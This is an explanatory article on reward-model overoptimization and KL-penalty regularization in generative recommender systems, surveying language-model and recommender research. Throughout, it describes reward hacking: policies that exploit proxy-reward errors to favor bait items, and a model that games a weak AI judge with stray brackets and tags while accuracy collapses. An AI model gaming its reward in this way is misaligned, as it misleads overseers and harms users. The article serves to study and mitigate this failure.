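# Reward-model overoptimization and reference-policy regularization in recommender systems

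## What is a recommender aligned to a learned reward, and what is its anchor?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few videos, products or posts to show each person from a catalog too large to browse. For years most large systems worked as a chain of separate models: one fetched candidates, another ranked them, and sometimes a third laid out the page. Since 2024 Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and a growing number of other companies have replaced parts of that chain with a generative recommender, a single model that produces its recommendations piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. They also adopted the training method used for chatbots, in which the model first learns to imitate recorded behavior and reinforcement learning then pushes it toward outputs that score well.

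The weak point of this method is the score, which usually comes from a second model that predicts how users would respond. The predicted score can keep rising after users' actual responses have stopped improving, and training past that point is called overoptimization. The usual remedy is an anchor, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which in most systems is the model trained to imitate past behavior.

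### Imitating the log

Recommenders are trained on a log of who saw or chose which item, and what they did next. A policy is a rule that assigns each possible recommendation a probability given a user's history. The behavior policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, that was running when the company collected its log. Companies often cannot write this policy down. *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, a 2026 paper by Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues at Stanford, Netflix and Meta, describes it as often too complex and too inaccessible to estimate. Builders therefore train a model on the log and treat that model as the record of past behavior.

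Before a language model can generate products, each product must be represented as tokens. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework, passes each item's title and description through a text encoder, which returns a vector. A quantizer picks the closest of 256 stored code vectors, subtracts it, and repeats the search on the remainder with a new set of 256, for three rounds in all. The three chosen codes form the item's semantic ID. A language model reads a user's past items as codes and generates the three codes of the next one, using a search that keeps the most probable sequences at each step to produce a ranked list. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model that gives each title and each homepage row a single token and generates the whole page, left to right and top to bottom.

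The first round of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behavior cloning, which raises the probability the model gives to whatever the log contains. Kong and colleagues train on the next item the user interacted with, so their model copies users' choices. Wang and colleagues train on homepages that Netflix's production system served and that drew a positive response, so their model mostly copies the older recommender. They call this stage pretraining because they start from scratch, but note that the data look more like SFT data. Both kinds of copying are limited because, as Chidambaram and colleagues point out, pure imitation gives an accidental click or a clickbait click the same weight as an item the person enjoyed.

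### Where the score comes from

For chat models, the score comes from people who compare answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence of SFT on demonstrations, training a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and optimizing the policy against that reward model. A recommender company has less need for annotators because its users continually supply clicks, watch time, completions and ratings.

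Users give feedback only on recommendations they saw, but reinforcement learning also requires scores for recommendations nobody has seen. Netflix therefore uses both a reward system and a reward model. The reward system converts observed feedback on a page into a number, counting abandoned titles against the page. The reward model, another transformer, predicts that number for any page the policy might generate, and the policy is trained to increase the predicted reward.

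Elsewhere the reward model is often a model the company already had. *OneMall* (2026), on Kuaishou's shopping service, combines several probabilities from a ranking model into one reward. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), which reports work at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, also takes its rewards from a production ranker and treats that ranker as noisy. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen collaborative-filtering model, which scores an item for one user from patterns in many users' histories. Rewards can also be based on something other than engagement. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) uses a judge's score as the reward for each product. The default reward in MiniOneRec involves no learned model. It combines a point for naming the item the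 user really chose next with a penalty for confident wrong answers.

### Three ways to push a policy toward the score

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples outputs from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score above a baseline estimated by an extra network. It clips the objective so that, within each update, moving an output's probability beyond a set fraction in the favored direction brings no further gain. This limits each update, but the policy can still move far from its starting point over many updates.

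Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the extra value network. It draws several recommendations for the same user (sixteen in the experiments of Li and colleagues), subtracts the group's average score from each one's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Each recommendation is therefore judged only against the others in its group. The standard objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Netflix uses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

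Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It trains the policy on pairs in which one item was preferred to the other, and raises the preferred item's probability relative to the other's, measuring both against the reference policy. But users of recommender systems seldom compare pairs of items. They leave ratings or watch times instead, and Chidambaram and colleagues observe that building pairs for items users never saw requires a learned reward model again.

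Kuaishou has tried several methods. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) lists DPO and ECPO for the company's OneRec recommender, GBPO for OneRec-V2, and GRPO for the search system OneSearch-V2. The extra stage does not always improve results. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) started DPO, GRPO and a third method from a shared SFT model that recommends creators. The best DPO run only matched SFT, and the other two methods fell below their reference. The paper attributes this to a policy so concentrated that its samples were near-duplicates, which left little difference in reward to learn from.

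### The penalty and the policy it leads to

Keeping a policy near a reference requires a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one user, with π(a) the new policy's probability for item a and π₀(a) the reference policy's, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ],

where the sum runs over all items and natural logarithms give a result in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree on every item and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping the policies changes the answer. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes what the order used here implies: the penalty is large when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little.

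Training then maximizes expected reward minus a multiple β of that divergence:

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues add the second term because the reward model is imperfect, and without a penalty the policy may drift far from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues apply the same argument to recommenders. Their reward model learned from pages that the production policy generated, so it is most reliable on similar pages. Penalizing the new policy for moving away from the imitation model keeps it where the reward model's scores are reliable.

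This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step and which takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages under π, so they fit under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / ( π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) ) ].

The quantities π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, makes them into a proper policy:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Substituting π\* into the sum leaves

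J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero, and it equals zero only when π is π\*. So π\* is the best policy under the penalty. It is the reference policy with each item's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Chidambaram and colleagues derive the same formula, using the behavior policy as the anchor and λ in place of β.

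Under this formula, an item with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its predicted reward, while an item with a tiny probability can become much more likely. Adding the same constant to every reward for a given user changes nothing. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a published β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Li and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, which seems like a very weak constraint, but their GRPO training also rescaled the rewards within each group, so the formula describes their run only roughly.

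The formula also treats each recommendation as a single choice with an immediate reward. Chidambaram and colleagues extend it to sequences by replacing r with the summed reward. A recommendation's effect on what a person later wants counts only if it changes that sum.

### Two ways for the reward to be wrong

The general worry is older than machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know the later paraphrase, now called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at what the score measures, but that score, called the proxy reward,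 no longer tracks the true reward it was meant to represent.

In a recommender, the learned reward can diverge from what it is meant to measure in two ways. One is estimation error, the gap between the engagement that the reward model predicts and the engagement that would occur. Each user interacts with a small fraction of the catalog, so the model has to extrapolate to nearly everything else, and some of its predictions are too high. A policy that picks the highest-scoring item out of thousands will therefore pick overestimates more often than chance would.

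Li and colleagues found a learned reward misleading a policy in roughly this way. They trained a recommender for Amazon beauty products with the frozen collaborative-filtering score as its reward, and the number of different items it ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. The scoring model's own rankings were much less narrow, with 3,407 different items in first place for the same users. The researchers then split each score into the item's average over all users and a part specific to each user. Training on the average alone left 32 different items in first place. The overall hit rate barely moved, from 0.0851 to 0.0843, but among users whose next item was moderately popular, it fell by 9 to 56 percent across the study's four settings. The policy had gained reward by favoring items that score well for everyone, but those users' actual choices did not match the scores.

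The target gap is the difference between the engagement that occurs and what is good for the user. Netflix's reward system gives a higher reward to a television show that someone finishes in one night than to a film they leave after ten minutes, and Wang and colleagues interpret the binge as stronger satisfaction. That is often correct, but if a viewer meant to stop at eleven and regrets the night the next day, a reward model could predict all of the viewing correctly and still favor recommendations that are bad for the viewer. Netflix tries to narrow this gap by using live experiments to tune the reward system toward long-term satisfaction. However, *GenRec* (2026), which describes another Netflix recommender, explains that true long-term metrics are noisy and slow to arrive, so its reward models rely on more stable proxies from historical data, such as engagement that brings members back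 to the service. That engagement can include habits that members would like to break.

More data, particularly on items that users seldom see, reduces estimation error but not the target gap, since even a perfect forecast of watch time only predicts watch time. The argument for the anchor also applies far better to estimation error than to the target gap. Predictions are more trustworthy near the logged data, which is a good reason to stay there, but engagement can misrepresent a person's interests as easily where the log has plenty of data as where it has little. If past users clicked a lot of clickbait, an SFT model of their clicks recommends clickbait, and the penalty keeps the new policy close to that model.

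### Three items, worked through

A catalog of three items shows how the penalty behaves. One item is useful, one is routine, and one is bait. The reference policy recommends them with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The reward model predicts engagement of 1, 0.5 and 3. Their true values are 1, 0.5 and −1, so the reward model is right about the first two and badly wrong about the bait. The solution above gives these results:

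| β | Useful | Routine | Bait | Predicted engagement | True value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.749 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.374 | 0.009 | 0.83 | 0.795 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.249 | 0.074 | 1.02 | 0.728 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.362 | 0.068 | 0.569 | 2.10 | −0.17 | 3.4 |

At a β of 1, the bait's weight before rescaling is 0.001 × e³, or about 0.02, while the useful item's is 0.5 × e, or about 1.36. Training therefore mostly moves probability from the routine item to the useful one, and true value goes up. True value peaks at just under 0.8 when β is a little above 0.8. As the penalty weakens further, the bait's high predicted reward begins to outweigh its low starting probability, and true value falls. Below a β of about 0.53, users would be better off with the imitation model. Predicted engagement rises all the way down the table,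 so a team that watched only that column would think the recommender was steadily improving. Experiments on language models have measured the same rise and fall in true reward.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generation with authors at Kuaishou, gives the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimal policy as their ratio under the reference policy times the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. In our example, the useful item is 500 times as likely as the bait under the reference policy, but the bait's predicted reward is higher by 2. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the bait's odds against the useful item by e^(2/β), which is about 7 at a β of 1, about 55 at 0.5 and nearly 800 at 0.3. The bait becomes more likely than the useful item when β falls below about 0.32.

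With no penalty, the policy would recommend bait every time, for a true value of −1. Predicted engagement is therefore a "hackable" proxy in the sense He and colleagues adopt, because a policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The best choice of β gains about 0.05 in true value over the reference, while the worst loses about 1.75. The policy's divergence from the reference is also a weak warning sign. At a β of 0.5, the bait is 74 times as likely as under the reference, but the divergence is only 0.35 nats.

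The table is the same whichever error produced the bait's score of 3. The reward model may have had too little data on the item to predict that users would leave at once. That is estimation error, and showing the item to a small test group for a week would correct it. Alternatively, users may engage with the bait exactly as the model predicts but be worse off for it. That is a target gap, and the same test would only confirm the score.

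In either case, ideal training with a fixed reward model, reference policy and β moves the policy toward π\* and stops there. A real run may stop short or wander because it uses samples and a model of limited size. In the ideal case the anchor does limit drift, though the policy at that limit can have a true value of −0.17. The limit can also move if the reward model, the reference policy or β changes. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which Kuaishou's engineers replaced the pre-trained reference model with the current policy, and they kept the change. A company that retrains its imitation model on logs from its latest recommender also moves the reference, even if nobody decides to.

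## What did language-model experiments find about overoptimization and the KL penalty?

The true values were given in the three-item catalog, but in real training runs they are unknown, and paying people to judge a model's output at every stage is expensive. For years, researchers therefore often saw overoptimization but seldom measured it carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against one of these proxies and scored the results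 with the gold model, which gave them both the proxy reward and the true reward at every point.

### The shape of the decline

The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here PPO, changes the model itself. For both methods, distance from the starting policy was measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence was calculated from n alone as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples.

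With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength β used earlier. Roughly, α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Setting the slope to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and true reward returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and true reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Over the long stretch between the peak and this return, the model still beats the one it started from but gets worse with further training, so a team that only compared the new model with the starting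 one would miss the problem.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and the one for reinforcement learning breaks down very close to the initial policy. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they then sampled up to 60,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also scored it well. With a hundred samples, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado. The proxy scored it above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it well below (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. For this question, the proxy's top answer at 30,000 samples was a decent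 one about potholes.

Random overestimates alone would not produce this decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so true reward falls short of the proxy score but still rises with it. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward on average. For true reward to fall, there must be another problem, such as heavy-tailed errors or a proxy that is inaccurate on outputs unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the second. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

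Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak true reward. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit reward models of every size, while β decreased smoothly as the reward model grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which true reward peaked.

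### Penalty or early stopping?

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted gold reward against divergence. The runs all followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, but its gold reward there was not measurably higher than that of an unpenalized run at the same divergence. The penalized policies did score higher on the proxy at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger.

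The researchers concluded that the KL penalty acts much like early stopping, which means ending training before true reward declines. If so, the penalty's strength determines where on the true-reward curve a run ends up but does not raise the curve. A team could instead train without a penalty, save copies of the model along the way and keep the best one. Either method needs some measure of true reward to find the right place to stop. The penalty's advantage is that an unattended run settles instead of continuing to train as true reward falls.

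Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, so even their runs without a KL penalty drifted slowly from the initial policy.

Later evidence suggests that a KL penalty is not always equivalent to early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions, using early stopping in every condition, and had an AI judge compare the models' answers with reference answers. A 3-billion-parameter model won 26.3 percent of comparisons after SFT, 44.2 percent after reinforcement learning without a penalty and 52.8 percent with a KL penalty. If the penalty only stopped training early, the last two figures should have been about equal. The penalty also helped a 1.5-billion-parameter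 model, raising its win rate from 21.7 to 27.6 percent in an experiment that repeated the whole pipeline three times. The training did not restrain each update as PPO does, which may be why an explicit penalty helped more. The best results, 59.2 percent for the larger model and 29.2 percent for the smaller, came from a different method with no KL penalty, which steers training away from policies where small changes would sharply change the reward.

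Whether the penalty helps also depends on how good the reward is. On school mathematics problems with a rule-based check of the answer, Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent. When a weak AI judge supplied the reward instead, a somewhat larger model trained without the penalty learned to get high rewards by adding stray brackets and tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5 percent. Some developers have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, but Lambert describes it as still the most popular regularizer in training on human feedback as of 2026. The weak-judge result is more relevant to recommenders because their engagement models are also learned.

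### The same hump without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization occurs in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to hack. They also tested two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

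Win rates rose and then fell with divergence for all three methods. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found the peak at 30 to 40 percent of the data in a similar experiment. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's curve, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than its exact formula.

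DPO has no separate reward score to exploit, so Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data. Preference pairs constrain only the answers they contain. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain only two judgments. One person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest when those two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent achieves this, but so does one that gives each 5 percent and the unseen third answer 90 percent. In a toy problem with one preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

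### How much divergence can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each response a suitable candidate with probability p, so p measures how often a label collected for one prompt is useful for another. The reference policy chooses among candidates without knowing their rewards. If training uses M comparisons and the policy's average divergence from the reference is at most K nats, the expected gain in true reward satisfies

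gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Each term inside the minimum has a short proof. For the divergence, the argument uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the chosen response's reward and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R is an ordinary normal draw, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

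gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data term comes from counting the labeled responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected value is μ, however highly a reward model scores it. Only labeled responses that also suit the prompt can bring a gain, and on average there are at most 2pM of them. Even a policy that always chose the best of them could gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

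Suppose a team has 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand suits a given prompt. Then 2pM is 600 and log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4. The gain cannot exceed 3.58σ, and moving more than 6.4 nats from the reference cannot raise that limit. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful divergence grows to 8.7 nats and the limit rises by about 17 percent, to 4.17σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization. They also construct a dataset, a proxy and a reference policy for which the best policy within the budget comes within a constant factor of the bound, so a better proof could not remove the logarithm.

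The bound limits how high true reward can go, but it doesn't explain why true reward eventually falls in Gao's experiments. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy for each response is the average true reward given the data, so an unlabeled response gets the score μ. With such a proxy, every policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, so further optimization cannot lower expected true reward. Real reward models instead give confident scores to responses that their training data barely covers. This overconfidence causes overoptimization in this setting, and one could try to correct it in the reward model itself.

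To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached during optimization. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for a straight line. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The experiment therefore supports slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than it supports the specific √(log M) form.

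The fit held even though the gold rewards were not exactly normal and, in the noisy runs, a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. But the researchers used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses by the exponential formula for the optimal policy, without training any policies. Their published fits also concern the height of the peak, so the advice on how K should grow still rests mainly on the theory.

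### Repairing the reward instead

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to answers that its data do not support. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train one against an opponent that draws 64 answers and picks the one the reward model scores highest. Training lowers the scores of these picks relative to the reference policy's answers, but the reward model must also predict the human preferences in the dataset, so an answer can keep a high score only if lowering it would contradict the data.

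They then trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize posts, with and without a KL penalty, and an AI judge compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The SFT model they started from won 25.6 percent of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
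| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty led to very poor results with the ordinary reward. With the pessimistic reward, the penalty was unnecessary and even did some harm, presumably because the reward already made the policy cautious and the penalty made it more so. The policy from the best run moved more than 100 nats from the reference and still produced good summaries, so a large divergence does not by itself mean failure. But it beat ordinary penalized training by only 0.6 points. The gain was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where the share of positive text rose from 91.8 to 98.3 percent.

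These results are consistent with Gao's comparison of penalties and early stopping. The 7.2 percent was measured at the end of an unpenalized run, and an earlier checkpoint might have done much better.

KL divergence from the starting policy is a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the reward model's training text and used it to flag answers containing words that this text did not support in context. The reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9 percent of answer pairs without such words, but on only 58.1 percent of pairs with them, not far above chance. The policy produced more unsupported answers as ordinary training went on. Penalizing only those answers let the policy move further from its starting point before gold reward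 fell than an ordinary KL penalty did.

A method can also be too pessimistic about its reward model. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared several methods by the highest gold reward each reached. Optimizing for the worst reward function consistent with a given error budget reached 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. A less pessimistic version reached 1.43. It minimizes regret, the shortfall from the best policy one could have chosen knowing the errors, so it gives up less of what the proxy gets right. Someone still has to decide how much to distrust the reward model, just as they would have to choose the strength of a KL penalty.

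### From answers to catalogs

Recommenders also have the conditions that can produce the hump, namely a fixed learned reward, training data from a limited region and an optimizer that can leave that region. But a divergence that is safe for a chatbot is no guide to what is safe for a feed. The divergence for one recommendation cannot exceed log(1/q), where q is the smallest probability the reference gives to any item. If the reference spread its choices evenly over a million items, the limit would be 13.8 nats. A summary can reach 114 nats because divergence adds up word by word, as it would over a page of many recommendations. Real references are far from even, and the limit is higher when they almost never show some items.

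A huge catalog gives the optimizer more overestimates to find, although no catalog is as large as the set of possible paragraphs. The catalog's size matters less than how much of it has labels. Recommenders mostly learn from scalar labels such as watch time, and the data half of Aouad's proof applies to these almost unchanged because it counts only the distinct responses with labels. M scalar labels cover at most M items, so log(1 + pM) replaces log(1 + 2pM). Knowing each labeled item's reward exactly, or recording a million more views of an item that already has a label, would not raise this limit.

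Sparse feedback is harder to fit into the model, since the same video can be excellent for one person and useless for another. If everyone had the same taste, one user's label would apply to all users, and the ceiling would depend on how many items had been rated by at least one person. If tastes had nothing in common, only a user's own history would count, and the data would support no gain on items that user had never seen. Real recommenders fall between these extremes because they infer a person's tastes from those of similar people. The model excludes such inference by assuming that unlabeled responses are independent of labeled ones. The bound therefore can't be used to set K for a real platform, but it gives a reason to doubt that a tenfold larger log justifies a tenfold looser anchor to the reference policy.

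Recommender logs also differ from the setting of Aouad and colleagues, who assume that whoever picks the pairs for labeling knows nothing about their rewards. A log contains items that an earlier system expected people to like. Items outside it may be worse than average, and a reward model trained on the log has few examples of how bad they can be.

Recommenders have one clear advantage in that fresh labels arrive all the time. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run of total distance d into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each would add βd log k to the true reward, provided that the constants stay the same and distances add across stages. The fresh labels would correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar inputs but would not remove the ordinary noise that makes true reward fall short of high scores.

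These results all concern estimation error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, because it defines the gold model as the truth. On a platform, live engagement tests would serve as the gold model. If the problem is a target gap, meaning that engagement itself differs from what users want, measured engagement may never fall, so a team waiting for it to peak would have no reason to stop optimizing.

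## When does a KL penalty fail in theory, and do recommenders meet those conditions?

A KL penalty protects users only if small departures from the reference policy can do little harm and the reference policy is itself safe. Three research groups examined these conditions in 2024, and each found cases where a policy stays within a KL limit but still performs badly. Their theorems are general, so whether they apply to a recommender depends on its reward and training data.

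### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how common very large errors are. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that this probability multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

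If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof makes a rare, high-scoring region slightly more common. Suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of a score above t is t⁻², which gives a mean of 2. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million. A new policy raises this to one in a thousand and scales everything else down to match. Its divergence from the reference is

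0.001 log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

A thousandth of the recommendations now score above 10,000. Scores in that region average 20,000, so this adds about 20 to the mean. Shifting probability to even higher scores can raise the mean more with less KL divergence. For example, giving scores above 100 million a probability of one in a million adds about 200 to the mean, with a KL divergence of 0.00002 nats.

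A small divergence cannot raise a light-tailed reward by much. For a normal distribution, the gain is at most σ√(2K), so a divergence of 0.0105 nats allows a gain of only 0.145 standard deviations. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny divergence therefore leaves it almost unchanged, and a heavy-tailed proxy can rise without limit while users get roughly what the reference policy already gave them. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem the true reward merely fails to improve.

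The formula for the optimal policy is also undefined for a heavy-tailed reward. Its scaling constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite at every β, so no penalty strength gives the objective a finite maximum. But the theorem shows only that bad policies exist within the divergence budget. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary penalized training would increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve the true reward. They consider the danger greater when a team fixes the divergence, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

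The same paper also shows that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Without independence, this result can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. A very high score then almost always comes from a response with a middling true reward and a large positive error, so selecting ever more strictly for the score raises the average true reward only to about 1.

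Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search found a string that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's usual output. Llama was so unlikely to produce this string that using it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean score by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, but the results suggest that the reward distributions have light tails.

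Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in their experiments, so light tails did not prevent it if their reward models resembled these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true quality, in that whatever produced a large error also made the answer worse.

### Which recommender rewards have a limit?

A finite catalog has a highest-scoring item, so strictly speaking, no score over single items can be heavy-tailed. Rewards for chatbots with a limited text length are bounded too, so Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. For a recommender, the important quantity is the gap between the highest possible score and a typical one.

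Watch time is the most worrying case. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) describes it as the primary engagement signal on short-video platforms. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that users skip most videos quickly and watch a few for a long time. Some platforms cap the recorded time at the video's length, while others count replays and can record more. The researchers describe watch time as long-tailed, but they model it with one exponential distribution for skips and several normal distributions for longer viewing. That mixture is light-tailed in Kwa's sense, but this follows from the choice of model, and a good fit to ordinary views is weak evidence about extreme watch times.

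A policy can still exploit reward-model errors heavily when watch time is capped. Suppose people watch a recommended video for 20 seconds on average. The catalog also contains a three-hour recording that the reference policy recommends once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly predicts that users will watch all of it. Recommending it once in a thousand times raises average predicted watch time by 10.8 seconds, or more than half, while adding only 0.006 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. The cap is so far above the average that the KL penalty works little better than it would with no cap.

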